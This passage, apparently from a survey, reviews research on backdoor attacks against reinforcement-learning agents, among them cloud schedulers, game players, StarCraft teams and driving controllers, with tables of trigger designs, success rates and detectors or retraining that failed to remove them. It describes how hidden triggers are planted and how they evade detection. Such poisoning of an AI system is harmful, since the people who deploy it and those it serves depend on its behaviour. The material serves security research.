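Ashcraft and Karra introduced the idea of an *in-distribution trigger*, a pattern that the normal environment can produce. An attacker can present such a trigger by arranging things in the world, without altering the signal between the sensor and the network. For contrast, they also backdoored an agent that plays the Atari game Boxing, using a trigger that the game never produces by itself, a greyed-out corner of the screen. This trigger lowered the agent's average score from 52 to −60. The cloud jobs in the attack by Yu and colleagues are also in-distribution, and the trigger in that attack is an actual sequence.

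### A backdoor in a cloud scheduler

Yu and colleagues trained a policy to distribute 1,000 incoming jobs among ten virtual machines. Five of the machines suit jobs that mostly compute, and the other five suit jobs that mostly read and write data. The policy is a recurrent Q-network with two LSTM layers for memory. It estimates the long-term reward of sending the current job to each machine and normally picks the machine with the highest estimate. The reward compares a job's ideal running time with the time the customer waits, so a policy trained on the reversed reward learns to cause delays.

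They tested four triggers at five arrival rates between 10 and 30 jobs a second. These are the averages over the five rates:

| Trigger | Length of trigger | Length of effect | Attack success | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four conditions joined by "and" | 4 jobs | 7 jobs | 99.0% | 96.8% |
| Includes an "or" | 4 jobs | 4 jobs | 97.8% | 98.0% |
| Includes an if-then-else | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 96.0% | 96.6% |
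| Longer series joined by "and" | 6 jobs | 3 jobs | 98.4% | 98.4% |

The paper's abstract gives an average clean performance of 97.8 per cent and an average attack success rate of 97.5 per cent. In the detailed results these two averages are reversed, so the abstract has probably swapped them. Either way, the backdoored schedulers lost two or three per cent of normal performance, with larger losses for triggers with longer effects.

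Yu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the scheduler's performance falls when the trigger is present, but they don't say how far it has to fall. They also measured how closely the effect's duration matched the attacker's plan, and the match averaged 97.7 per cent. They call their attack sustainable, which they define as surviving common defences, but they didn't test it against any.

One activation does little harm because its effect is brief. At 20 jobs a second, an effect spanning seven jobs lasts about a third of a second. An average job takes a tenth of a second on a suitable machine, so even if the scheduler sent all seven to the same idle machine, the last would wait only about 0.3 seconds, or somewhat longer if some of the jobs didn't suit the machine. The damage increased when Yu and colleagues extended the effect to 42 jobs, and when they raised the arrival rate to 55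 jobs a second. Two triggers in quick succession tended to do more harm than two spaced further apart, because the queues from the first attack had not yet cleared. An attacker would therefore have to repeat the trigger often, and each repetition would leave another copy of it in the job log.

### Why the if-then-else trigger was harder to learn

Most of the schedulers finished learning in about 500 iterations, but those with the if-then-else trigger took longer. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the trigger's more complex logic and the LSTM's limited capacity. Doubling the neurons to 128 helped, and doubling the LSTM layers to four helped more. Trigger length can't explain the slower learning, because the longest trigger gave the lowest training loss.

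The conditions suggest a more specific explanation. The third job has to be between 3.5 and 8 units smaller than the second, and whether the drop exceeds 6 units determines which way the last job has to go. The network therefore has to distinguish a drop of 5.9 from one of 6.1, although job sizes have a standard deviation of 20. It then has to keep the result in memory while the fourth job arrives.

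A network can approximate a trigger made of "and" conditions by adding up the evidence for each condition and reacting when the total is high enough. This doesn't work for the if-then-else trigger, because a large final increase is evidence for the trigger after a drop of 7 but against it after a drop of 5. The network has to learn how the two conditions interact, and it has fewer examples of each ending, since each appears in only about half of the poisoned sequences. The "or" trigger is easier because both of its alternatives lead to the same last condition, so the network doesn't need to store which one occurred.

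The if-then-else trigger also had the lowest success rate, 91 per cent at 10 jobs a second, but it reached 99 per cent at 30. Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the heavier load, which makes harmful assignments easier to find.

### Did the schedulers learn the whole sequence?

The high success rates don't prove that the schedulers learned the complete formulas. The four-job "and" trigger contains an upward jump of more than 90 units, which ordinary traffic also produces about once in 1,400 jobs. A scheduler that had learned only to misbehave for seven jobs after any such jump would respond to every real trigger. In a clean run of 1,000 jobs, it would misfire 0.7 times on average and mishandle about five jobs, lowering its clean performance by roughly half a percentage point. Yu and colleagues measured a loss of 3.2 points for this trigger, so their results fit this simpler rule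 as well as the full sequence.

Testing the scheduler on near-miss sequences could show whether it learned the whole formula or the shortcut. For example, the job sizes 159, 160, 251 and 234 satisfy every condition of this trigger except the first, which requires the second job to be slightly smaller than the first. A scheduler that had learned the whole formula would ignore this sequence, while one that had learned the shortcut would misbehave. Yu and colleagues don't report such a test. Without one, their experiment is good evidence that a recurrent policy can react to past jobs for a planned length of time, but weaker evidence that it can recognise a precise four-job pattern.

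### Coloured walls and near misses

Near misses were a practical problem in *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025). The agents had to solve a version of the T-junction maze from the TrojAI programme in which every wall square has one of six random colours. Their memory consisted of two GRU layers. The trigger was a particular pattern of wall colours, and after observing it the agent was supposed to walk to the wrong object.

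Many backdoored agents chose the wrong object when the trigger was absent, especially if the walls resembled it. Ashcraft and colleagues therefore changed half of the clean training environments so that the walls differed from the trigger in only a few squares, while the agents still had to choose the correct object. This reduced these errors, as Yang and colleagues had expected punishing unintended activation to do.

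The experiment used three triggers: three squares in the starting room, nine squares at the far end of the corridor, and all twelve squares together. With the starting-room trigger, the agent has to remember the colours while it walks down the corridor. Yang and colleagues found the same kind of persistent effect in 2019. This experiment is not an exact replication, but it came from a different research group and used a different type of recurrent network, which makes it less likely that the 2019 result was peculiar to one LSTM. The far-end trigger also requires memory because, as Reese and colleagues explain, it is out of view by the time the agent walks towards one of the objects.

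The twelve-square trigger is a simple sequence trigger because the agent passes its two parts at different times and must remember the starting room to check both. However, the published results cover only episodes with no trigger and episodes with the complete trigger. An agent that ignored the starting room and reacted only to the nine squares at the end would do well in both, because those nine squares match by chance in only about one in 10 million episodes.

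The near-miss training weakly discourages this shortcut. It penalises the shortcut only when all the altered squares are in the starting room, leaving the nine squares at the end intact. This happens a quarter of the time if the training environment alters one random square out of twelve, and one time in 22 if it alters two. A test with the correct colours at the end and random colours in the starting room would show whether the agents had learned both parts.

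Ashcraft and colleagues report a success rate of 100 per cent for 24 backdoored agents, but they had selected these agents for that score. Of all 360 attempts to train a backdoored agent for this maze, 242 (67 per cent) reached 95 per cent success with the trigger and 310 (86 per cent) reached it without the trigger, so at least 192 did both. Training without a backdoor reached 95 per cent success in only 90 of 180 attempts. Ashcraft and colleagues think the extra training that a backdoor requires may also have improved the agents' normal behaviour.

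Between 53 and 67 per cent of attempts produced a working backdoor. That rate is high enough for an attacker, who can discard the failures and deliver an agent that worked, although each agent needed hundreds of millions of training observations. The rate does not show how common backdoors are in policies already in use, because the researchers planted all of the backdoors themselves.

### From simulated grids to physical machines

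Much recent work on single agents still uses triggers that fit into one observation. The triggers in *UNIDOOR* (2025) are fixed sensor values, such as a cart position of −4.8 in a pole-balancing task. Ashcraft and colleagues also trained a simulated wheeled robot whose network had no memory and processed one reading at a time. Its trigger was two moving blocks that kept a fixed position relative to the robot, which looked like a sequence, but each reading had to contain the whole trigger.

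Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, tested a backdoor attack on a physical TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. They observe that researchers have studied such attacks mainly in simulation and have often assumed that the attacker can reliably control what the policy observes. An attacker can't do this on a real robot, so the team designed printed patches that keep working as conditions change. Their attack succeeded more consistently than earlier ones, but each patch is a visual trigger, not a sequence of events.

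A precise sequence would be harder to present to a physical machine. The size of a cloud job is an exact number that the customer chooses, whereas a reading from a tank's level sensor contains noise. The first condition of the four-job "and" trigger allows a range only 0.4 units wide. If each reading had noise with a standard deviation of 1 unit, or half a per cent of the average job size, an attacker who aimed at the middle of the range would satisfy this condition only about 11 per cent of the time. The attacker could train the policy to accept a wider range, but ordinary readings would then set off the backdoor more often.

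## Experiments in which another agent's behaviour is the trigger

When several agents share an environment, each observes what the others do, so an attacker who controls one of them can use a series of visible movements to trigger a backdoored policy. This gives the attacker an alternative to getting a precise sequence of readings through a noisy sensor, which may be hard. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) give the example of an attacker on the road, who can drive a car so that it changes what a nearby self-driving car's camera sees, but cannot make a landmark disappear.

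### An opponent that stands still

Wang and colleagues tested an attack of this kind in four two-player games. The players were simulated humanoids with 17 joints or four-legged "ants" with eight. In Run to Goal, which was run with both bodies, two agents face each other and race to separate finish lines. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner has to get past a blocker, and one of them always wins. In Sumo, an agent wins if it has touched its opponent and is still standing after the opponent falls. If the opponent falls before any contact, the game is a tie.

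In BackdooRL, the trigger activates a policy that makes the victim lose. This policy has to lose quickly, because the victim's memory must retain the trigger until the game is lost. Wang and colleagues say an LSTM's memory lasts a few hundred steps and fades with time. They trained the losing policy by reversing the game's reward and adding a penalty for every step. In the humanoid version of Run to Goal, it lost after 54 steps on average, while an agent that did nothing took 110. With ants, the difference was smaller (223 steps against 266). An ant that does nothing blocks its opponent's path, so it has to move aside to lose quickly.

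Wang and colleagues then recorded games in which a simple program switched from the winning to the losing policy when the opponent gave the trigger. A buyer who read that program would notice the switch, so the researchers used imitation learning to train a two-layer LSTM to copy the recorded actions. The recordings did not label the trigger, so the LSTM had to recognise the trigger from its effect on the observations.

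As the trigger, the opponent stood still for a short time. Wang and colleagues wanted behaviour that looks harmless to a human observer but differs from normal play. The opponent gave the trigger at the start of the game, except in Sumo, where it waited about 60 steps because a victim that fell before any contact would only tie. These are the results, with 1,000 games per environment:

| Game | Honest policy: win / tie / loss | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
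|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 51.0 / 3.0 / 46.0% | 49.9 / 5.1 / 45.0% | 23.8 / 2.4 / 73.8% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.4 / 1.4 / 51.2% | 47.1 / 0.7 / 52.2% | 9.9 / 69.3 / 20.8% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.5 / 0 / 50.5% | 49.9 / 0 / 50.1% | 17.0 / 0 / 83.0% |
| Sumo | 35.5 / 34.4 / 30.1% | 28.1 / 42.2 / 29.7% | 10.9 / 54.7 / 34.4% |

Without the trigger, the backdoored policies won about as often as honest ones in three of the games. In Sumo they won 7.4 percentage points less often, which is 3.6 times the standard error for samples of this size. They lost no more often than the honest policy there, so they tied more often.

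### When a tie counts as a success

The trigger lowered the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. Wang and colleagues write that it also raised the loss rate by 4 to 33 points, but in their own figures for Run to Goal with humanoids, the victim's loss rate fell from 52.2 to 20.8 per cent, while ties rose from 0.7 to 69.3 per cent. The opponent therefore won this game less often when it used the trigger.

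One way to allow for this is to count a tie as half a win. The victim's score then falls from 49.9 to 17.0 in You Shall Not Pass, from 52.5 to 25.0 in Run to Goal with ants, from 49.2 to 38.3 in Sumo, and from 47.5 to 44.6 in Run to Goal with humanoids. This last game has the largest drop in win rate but the smallest drop in score.

Whether a tie should count as a success for the attacker depends on the attacker's aim. A tie is enough for a saboteur who wants to stop a delivery robot from arriving, but not for a competitor who wants to arrive first. You Shall Not Pass gives the clearest evidence of the four because its results don't depend on how ties are counted.

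The honest results in the table come from games between two normal agents, so they don't show how an honest policy performs against an opponent that stands still. In a race, standing still should help the other side, so including that comparison would probably make the backdoor look stronger. *Fox in the Henhouse* reports such a comparison for the Atari game Pong, where an honestly trained policy's average return rose slightly, from 18.9 to 19.4, when its opponent stood still for 30 per cent of its time steps.

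### How long the trigger has to last

Wang and colleagues also varied how long the opponent stood still. The table gives the victim's win rate, with the tie rate in brackets for the two games where ties were common.

| Steps standing still | Run to Goal (ants) | Run to Goal (humanoids) | You Shall Not Pass | Sumo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.9% | 11.2% (84.8%) | 27.8% | 15.9% (81.3%) |
| 10 | 31.7% | 14.9% (84.6%) | 19.9% | 8.7% (86.8%) |
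| 30 | 16.5% | 0% (85.5%) | 0% | 10.0% (57.9%) |
| 50 | 17.4% | 0% (95.0%) | 0% | 9.1% (55.7%) |
| 100 | 5.0% | 0% (90.6%) | 0% | 8.7% (54.5%) |

Longer triggers generally did more damage. In Sumo the win rate hardly changed beyond ten steps, but the victim's losses rose from 4.5 per cent at ten steps to 32.1 per cent at 30. In Run to Goal with humanoids, losses did not exceed 15 per cent at any length.

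The longest triggers are poor evidence that the victim uses memory. In a sample of 500 of the victim's games, most lasted only 60 to 70 steps, so an opponent that is meant to stand still for 100 steps will often do so until the game ends, and the victim can see the trigger the whole time it is losing.

The five-step trigger is a better test. In You Shall Not Pass, where the losing policy needs about 63 steps, this trigger cut the win rate from 49.9 to 27.8 per cent. With ants, where losing takes about 223 steps, it cut the win rate only to 40.9 per cent. A fading memory would produce this difference, although the two games differ in other ways too.

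Even here, the backdoor behaviour may not have depended entirely on the LSTM's memory. An opponent that has paused for five steps remains a little behind its usual position, and a victim that has started to fall will keep falling. A comparison with a policy without memory would show how much the LSTM contributed, but Wang and colleagues targeted only LSTM policies.

Two other triggers also worked: the opponent shifting to the left and the opponent keeping its left arm bent. The bent arm reduced the victim's win rate to between 0 and 4 per cent in the three humanoid games. But a single observation may show a bent arm completely, which would make it a single-step trigger. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) classes the BackdooRL attack as sequential, which fits the standing-still trigger better than the bent arm.

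The attack needed a lot of poisoned training data. With ants, the victim's win rate was 44.2 per cent at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, and fell to 26.0 per cent only at a poisoning rate of 40 per cent. This matters little to an attacker who produces all the data, but someone who can only add a few examples to another person's dataset could not carry out the attack.

### Retraining the victim on normal games

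A buyer who suspects a backdoor could try to remove it by training the policy further on normal games. Wang and colleagues tested this with 1,000 normal games and 200 passes of training, then presented the trigger again.

| Game | Wins with trigger, before | Wins with trigger, after | Share of the lost wins recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 58% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 9.9% | 5.0% | none |
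| You Shall Not Pass | 17.0% | 23.8% | 21% |
| Sumo | 10.9% | 22.5% | 67% |

Retraining helped in three games but worsened results in the fourth, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Another 500 passes changed the win rates by no more than about one point. They argue that normal games seldom contain the trigger, so retraining strengthens the winning policy but doesn't train the network to discard the losing one.

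These figures cover only wins, so they don't show whether retraining produced more ties or more losses in the humanoid version of Run to Goal, where most triggered games ended in ties.

A buyer would have to find the trigger before including it in the retraining games. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) notes that the search space is much larger when the trigger is made of continuous actions and its length is unknown.

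### A sparring partner that rewards the wrong move

In BackdooRL, the attacker controls all of the training. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, the victim's developer trains the policy on their own computers with their own rewards, and the attacker supplies only an opponent for the policy to practise against.

This opponent usually plays to win, but occasionally it stands still for four steps and watches what the victim does next. If the victim responds with the series of actions the attacker wants, the opponent plays badly for a while and lets the victim score. The victim's reward is genuine, so it learns to respond this way to a motionless opponent. After training, any opponent that knows the trigger can provoke the same response and exploit it.

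The experiments used three two-player Atari games and two training algorithms, PPO and DQN. In each case, one victim had an LSTM and the other had an image-processing network without recurrence. The opponent started the trigger with 3 per cent probability. The table shows how often a trigger at a random moment produced the complete response.

| Game | Algorithm | Without recurrence | With LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
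| Pong | PPO | 34.4% | 48.0% |
| Pong | DQN | 31.4% | 39.0% |
| Surround | PPO | 67.3% | 83.2% |
| Surround | DQN | 53.4% | 84.4% |
| Boxing | PPO | 35.0% | 91.3% |
| Boxing | DQN | 33.8% | 86.5% |

The response rarely occurred against a normal opponent, making up 0.7 per cent of the LSTM victim's behaviour in Surround. The trigger did more damage when the opponent used it more often. In Boxing, the LSTM victim trained with PPO had an average return of 82.6 without triggers, 67.9 when triggers took up 10 per cent of the opponent's time steps, and 13.1 at 30 per cent.

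### Did the victims need memory?

Every network received a stack of the last ten frames, so the victims could recognise the trigger sequence without recurrence. If each step adds one frame, the four-step trigger stays in the input throughout the four-step response. The networks without recurrence did respond to between a third and two thirds of the triggers.

The LSTM victims still responded more often in all six comparisons. *Fox in the Henhouse* attributes this to their ability to connect events far apart in time, since the opponent lets the victim score only after the response. If so, memory helped the victims learn the backdoor but was not needed to recognise the trigger. This explanation is plausible, but the two kinds of network also differ in other ways. A test with more than ten frames between trigger and response would be more conclusive.

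Another experiment in Pong suggests that the order of the steps was hard to learn even with an LSTM. The victim was meant to move down three times in response to a three-step trigger. The attack worked in 40 to 65 per cent of cases when the trigger repeated one action three times, but in only 14.5 per cent when it mixed different actions, such as up, up, down. Repeating an action has an obvious result, such as a paddle that has moved a long way or not at all, which the victim can recognise without tracking the order.

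These figures vary a good deal from one comparison to another. For a trigger of three idle steps and a response of three downward moves, the paper reports a success rate of 67.3 per cent in one place and 39.7 per cent in another. The gap between repeated and mixed triggers is larger than the gaps between most of the repeated triggers, but several training runs for each trigger would make it more convincing.

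### What limited access costs the attacker

When the attacker had less control over training, the attack sometimes damaged the victim's clean performance. In Pong, a victim without recurrence averaged a return of 15.3 after training against the malicious opponent, compared with 18.9 after training against an honest one. Lowering the trigger probability to 1 per cent almost eliminated the loss, and a third of the triggers still worked. In Simple Push, a game with continuous actions, the trigger worked in 78 per cent of cases, but the victim's return without the trigger dropped from −24.4 to −42.7. A developer who had also trained against a different opponent would probably notice a gap of that size.

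The malicious opponent also has to track its score and switch between kinds of behaviour. *Fox in the Henhouse* acknowledges that this takes slightly more than a plain neural network, so a careful developer might find the extra code.

One failed variant shows that success rates can depend on when the trigger is given. During training, a second network learned to choose the best moments for the trigger, replacing random timing. The success rate in training generally exceeded 80 per cent, but in Pong it dropped to between 12 and 26 per cent when the trigger was later given at random. The network had learned to pick moments when the victim could make the desired response without hurting its own performance.

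Retraining on normal games did little to remove the backdoor here too. In Surround, the LSTM victim's response rate fell from 83.2 to 69.5 per cent after 128,000 additional steps.

### One backdoored marine

An attacker may be able to defeat a whole cooperative team by backdooring just one member. Yu, Yan and Liu (2024), in *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a battle from the computer game StarCraft, with a separate learned agent controlling each of eight allied marines. Some earlier attacks on cooperative teams put a backdoor into every agent, and others needed an additional network to decide when to activate the backdoor.

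The attacked teams were trained with VDN and QMIX, two standard methods that combine the agents' individual estimates of future reward into one estimate for the team. VDN adds them up, while QMIX uses a small network that never lowers the team's estimate when an individual one rises. The estimates are combined only in training. During the battle, each agent decides alone, using its own observations and a GRU layer as its memory.

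The trigger spans five observations. An enemy level with the backdoored marine starts about 9 units away, moves in to about 6, then moves out, in and out again. At every step, its distance must fall within a range 0.2 units wide. Because the distances are measured from the backdoored marine, it can spoil the pattern by moving, whereas the cloud scheduler could not disrupt its own trigger.

The attacker started with a normally trained team and retrained one agent while the others stayed unchanged. The trigger appeared in 5% of the training episodes, and for 20 steps after it the agent was rewarded for harming the team.

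A VDN team without a backdoor won 95.6 per cent of its battles. Yu, Yan and Liu report an attack success rate of 91.6 per cent and a change in clean performance of 3.7 per cent. Both are relative changes in the win rate, so with the backdoor, the team won about 92 per cent of battles when the trigger was absent and 8 per cent when it was present. For QMIX, the attack success rate was 90.7 per cent and the change in clean performance was 3.9 per cent.

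An effect of 20 steps covers most of a battle. In the example that Yu, Yan and Liu analyse, the honest team had won by step 31, with four marines alive. The attack on the backdoored team lasted from step 11 to step 30.

### How one agent misleads the others

The other seven marines had no backdoor, and nothing changed their policies. They failed because they had learned to take their allies' positions into account. In normal training every ally is trying to win, so an agent that adjusts its own position to its allies' positions usually does well.

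The backdoored marine exploited this habit. After the trigger, it left the fighting but stayed where its teammates could see it. Some of them moved to worse positions or stopped shooting to move. The team normally concentrates its fire and kills the enemies one at a time. Now its fire was scattered, the marines still fighting had less support, and the whole team was killed, with the backdoored marine dying last.

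To train this behaviour, the attacker needs to know which of the marine's actions influence its teammates. At each step of the attack, the simulator first runs with the marine's normal action and records what the teammates do next. It then rewinds, restores every agent's hidden state, and runs again with the malicious action. Any difference in the teammates' next actions must come from the marine's action, and the marine earns a reward for each teammate whose action changed. Its reward also includes the team's normal reward, reversed.

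The two parts of the reward were more effective together than alone. Against VDN, combining them with equal weights gave a success rate of 91.6 per cent, compared with 79.1 per cent for the upside-down reward alone and 13.2 per cent for the reward for changing the teammates' actions alone. The last figure is presumably low because a different action is often just as good.

Some of the damage may come simply from losing the firepower of the marine that walks away. Battles in which one marine stood idle for 20 steps would show how much of the defeat this explains. The teammates' recorded actions did change, but a team without a backdoor might also scatter if one of its members left the line.

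### What BLAST adds

*BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) extended this attack by replacing the reversed reward with a more specific goal. The researchers picked the moment that followed the lowest team reward in recorded episodes and noted what each agent observed then. They gave the backdoored agent a higher reward the closer it brought its teammates' observations to the recorded ones. They kept the reward for changing the teammates' next actions.

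The experiments also covered more teams, with three allied marines on the map 3m and five allied units on 2s3z. They added a training method, MAPPO, which adjusts the agents' policies directly, using a network that evaluates the whole team's situation during training. The triggers lasted four or five steps, and the attack lasted 20 or 40.

| Map | Method | Wins, honest team | Wins, no trigger | Wins, with trigger | Attack success |
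|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | VDN | 95.6% | 93.7% | 3.1% | 96.7% |
| 8m | QMIX | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% | 95.1% |
| 8m | MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% | 81.1% |
| 3m | VDN | 97.4% | 95.5% | 0% | 100% |
| 3m | QMIX | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0% | 100% |
| 3m | MAPPO | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% | 86.5% |
| 2s3z | VDN | 95.1% | 93.6% | 4.3% | 95.5% |
| 2s3z | QMIX | 95.9% | 92.8% | 1.9% | 98.0% |
| 2s3z | MAPPO | 97.9% | 90.8% | 16.7% | 83.0% |

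On 8m, the map both studies used, the VDN team's win rate with the trigger was 3.1 per cent in the later study, down from about 8 per cent in the earlier one. The new goal accounts for part of the drop, since it reached 84.4 per cent by itself, compared with 79.1 per cent for the inverted reward.

Clean performance is harder to compare. Fang and colleagues report a change of 1.6 per cent for VDN on this map, measured on total reward per episode, while the 3.7 per cent in the earlier study refers to win rate. The win rate in *BLAST* changes by 2.0 per cent, which is still an improvement on the earlier study, but a smaller one than the 1.6 per cent figure suggests.

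MAPPO teams resisted the attack better on all three maps but lost more of their clean performance, up to 7.3 per cent of their normal win rate. The complete defeats of VDN and QMIX on 3m fit the idea that missing firepower plays a role, because losing one marine out of three weakens a team much more than losing one out of eight.

Fang and colleagues also used Pursuit, a game without shooting in which eight agents try to surround ten evaders. They show that the average reward fell in episodes with the trigger and recovered in those without it, but they give no success rate. In an example episode, the clean agents earned less during the attack than in the same episode without it, and most did not recover quickly afterwards. Fang and colleagues explain that the backdoored agent had drawn some of them to bad positions, and they needed time to return. The damage can therefore outlast the backdoored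 agent's misbehaviour.

As with the cloud scheduler, the StarCraft results don't show whether the agent learned the whole pattern. If computer-controlled enemies rarely back away, an agent could do well by reacting to any enemy that steps back once, and it would lose few extra clean games. Neither study reports tests on near-miss sequences such as a single step in and out. Fang and colleagues report that three existing detectors mostly missed the backdoor.

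### Comparing the attacks

| Study | Trigger | Memory needed | Attacker's access in training | What "success" counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Opponent stands still for 5 to 100 steps | Probably, when the trigger is short | Full control | No single rate; fall in the victim's wins |
| *Fox in the Henhouse* | Opponent stands still for 4 steps | None beyond ten stacked frames | Actions of one opponent | Triggers followed by the exact response |
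| Yu, Yan and Liu | Enemy moves in and out over 5 steps | Yes, for the full pattern | Retrains one team member | Relative fall in the team's win rate |
| Fang and colleagues | Enemy movement over 4 or 5 steps | Yes, for the full pattern | Retrains one team member | Relative fall in the team's win rate |

*Plan2Cleanse* describes triggers of this kind as often spanning tens or hundreds of time steps. In these four studies, the only triggers that long are the longer versions of the standing-still trigger, which repeat a single behaviour. The triggers with a definite order are four or five steps long.

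The StarCraft attacks are the strongest evidence that a backdoor can rely on memory, because their agents see one observation at a time and no single observation contains the trigger movement. However, they assume an attacker who can retrain a team member and rewind the simulator. *Fox in the Henhouse* assumes the least access, but its main trigger fits into the victim's input, so it is weaker evidence of reliance on memory.

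Applying the StarCraft formula for attack success to BackdooRL gives 53 per cent for Run to Goal with ants, 66 for You Shall Not Pass, 69 for Sumo and 79 for Run to Goal with humanoids. The rate is highest in the game where the trigger made the attacker win less often. The formula works better in StarCraft because the honest teams there won at least 95 per cent of their battles, so a fall in the win rate measures almost directly how often the attack prevented a win.

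## Experiments in driving and the distance to deployed controllers

A driver can present a trigger to a self-driving car by driving near it, without touching its sensors or software. Researchers have tested this in simulators, using both triggers that last a single instant and triggers that span several time steps.

### A trigger that lasts one instant

Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Stop-and-Go*, backdoored a controller meant to prevent traffic jams. The controller drives one automated car among human-driven ones on a 230-metre ring road in SUMO, a traffic simulator. Waves of braking and accelerating form on such a ring even without an obstacle, and a single car can smooth them out by choosing its speed well. The controller's network has no memory and takes as input only the current speeds and positions of its own car and the car ahead.

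The trigger is a combination of three values: the automated car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. In one test, the attacker's car slowed to 2.2 m/s while the automated car was 2.2 metres behind it and travelling at 4 m/s. A controller without the backdoor braked in this situation, but the backdoored one accelerated and hit the attacker's car a second later. The attack worked in all 20 runs with different starting conditions. When the trigger was absent, the backdoored controller's average total reward was 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the controller without the backdoor.

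This attack doesn't need memory, because accelerating closes the gap and keeps the trigger condition true until the cars collide. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues also built a backdoor that brings the traffic jams back. The car brakes in response to one combination of speeds and gap, then accelerates about five seconds later in response to another. Each combination triggers its own response, so the controller doesn't need to store the first one.

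### A manoeuvre the car has to remember

In *Don't Watch Me*, Yu and Liu (2022) designed triggers that unfold over time. They used highway-env, a simple simulator that gives the policy the positions, speeds and headings of its own car and six others. The policy can steer left or right, speed up, slow down or make no change. Its network has a GRU layer for memory and an attention layer, which gives more weight to the cars that matter most for the next decision.

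In the first highway trigger, the attacker's car starts 30 to 60 metres ahead in the lane to the right. It moves into the automated car's lane and speeds up, stays there for one time step, then returns to the right-hand lane and slows down. Each observation on its own shows a car in an ordinary position. In training, this manoeuvre changed the reward function for a fixed period so that it rewarded crashes and driving close to the car ahead. The other triggers were a five-step manoeuvre on the highway and four-step manoeuvres on a two-way road and in a roundabout.

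Yu and Liu also trained two simpler networks, one with attention but no memory and one with memory but no attention. The table shows how often a trigger led to a crash within the planned attack period. The figures in brackets are the crash rates of the same backdoored policies in drives without a trigger.

| Trigger | Attention, no memory | Memory, no attention | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, four steps | 4% (7%) | 39% (16%) | 100% (4%) |
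| Highway, five steps | 5% (6%) | 33% (18%) | 100% (2%) |
| Two-way road | 0% (0%) | 64% (16%) | 100% (4%) |
| Roundabout | 31% (36%) | 79% (54%) | 98.5% (24%) |

The trigger had no visible effect on the policy without memory. The attack's success rate on this policy in the roundabout was 31 per cent, but the policy also crashed in 36 per cent of normal drives there. The comparison between policies with and without memory, which BackdooRL lacked, makes *Don't Watch Me* good evidence that a backdoor can depend on memory.

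The comparison doesn't show whether the policy needed memory to recognise the manoeuvre, to continue the attack afterwards, or both. The crash came between 1.8 and 4.4 seconds after the manoeuvre on average, and the policy had to keep up the attack until then. The network also receives its own last reward as an input. If the tests supplied the attacker's reward after the trigger, this input could have helped the policy continue the attack.

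The full network's reward in normal driving differed by at most 3.1 per cent from that of a network without the backdoor. In a recorded highway drive, some other cars made manoeuvres similar to those in the trigger, but from different positions, apparently without setting off the backdoor. Yu and Liu report no systematic test of sequences that nearly match the trigger.

Yu and Liu tried two existing detectors on 24,000 recorded samples, 494 of them poisoned. Spectral signatures looks for samples whose internal values are outliers. Activation clustering divides the internal values into two groups, in the hope that one will contain the poisoned samples. Neither detector could separate the poisoned samples from the clean ones, and for some actions the grouping was the reverse of the correct one. They explain that in image classification each poisoned input goes with one malicious output, whereas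 here the trigger and the response are both spread over a series of states.

### Two cars passing at once

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, used the movements of two cars as the trigger. The assumed attacker works for a company that annotates driving data and can alter the recorded actions and rewards but cannot control training. A developer then trains a driving agent *offline*, meaning from the recorded data alone. The researchers poisoned 10 per cent of the data and ran their tests in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, on maps of three difficulty levels.

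In the simplest trigger, two cars pass the victim at the same time, one on each side. In another, one car passes while the other overtakes, and in the third, one car brakes suddenly while the other overtakes. The trigger is meant to make the victim turn sharply left or, in a second version of the attack, brake suddenly.

Chen and colleagues define these triggers in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when things happen. With times chosen as an example, two cars passing would read:

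F[8,10] (car 1 is in zone 1) ∧ F[8,10] (car 2 is in zone 2)

F[8,10] means "at some moment between second 8 and second 10", and ∧ means "and". The zones are small squares that the two cars have to reach. The cars don't have to arrive together. One could arrive at second 8 and the other at second 10, so the width of the time window determines how closely they have to coordinate.

A program then scores each trajectory, and a positive score means the trajectory satisfies the formula. In the usual method, the score for "in the zone" is the car's distance from the zone's boundary, positive inside and negative outside. F takes the highest value in the time window, and ∧ takes the lower of the two results. If car 1 gets 0.4 units inside its zone but car 2 gets no closer than 20 units to its own, the score is min(0.4, −20) = −20.

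The trajectories come from simple rule-based drivers, which keep to their lane, overtake or brake. If a trajectory fails, the program changes the cars' starting positions and speeds and tries again.

The next table shows how many trips failed to reach their destination when the victim's response was the left turn. The agent was trained with COptiDICE, an offline learning method. Each cell gives the figure for the backdoored agent without the trigger, then with it.

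| Map | Honest agent | Two cars pass | One passes, one overtakes | One brakes, one overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0% | 0 → 100% | 0 → 100% | 0 → 90% |
| Medium | 23% | 15 → 100% | 21 → 89% | 34 → 73% |
| Hard | 18% | 33 → 100% | 29 → 100% | 21 → 56% |

Each figure is an average over 100 trips. (The labels "medium" and "hard" seem to be swapped in some of the paper's other tables.) The trigger that needs the most coordination worked least well, and adding attacking cars also lowered the success rate when the share of poisoned data stayed the same.

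Chen and colleagues also tested two defences that a developer could apply during training. The first, smoothing the recorded actions, cut the failure rate for the braking response from 100 per cent to between 21 and 31 per cent, but the left-turn response still made every trip fail. The second, limiting the influence of unusual training samples and adding noise, did not change the failure rate for either response. The study did not test any method for finding a backdoor in a finished agent.

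### Training on near misses

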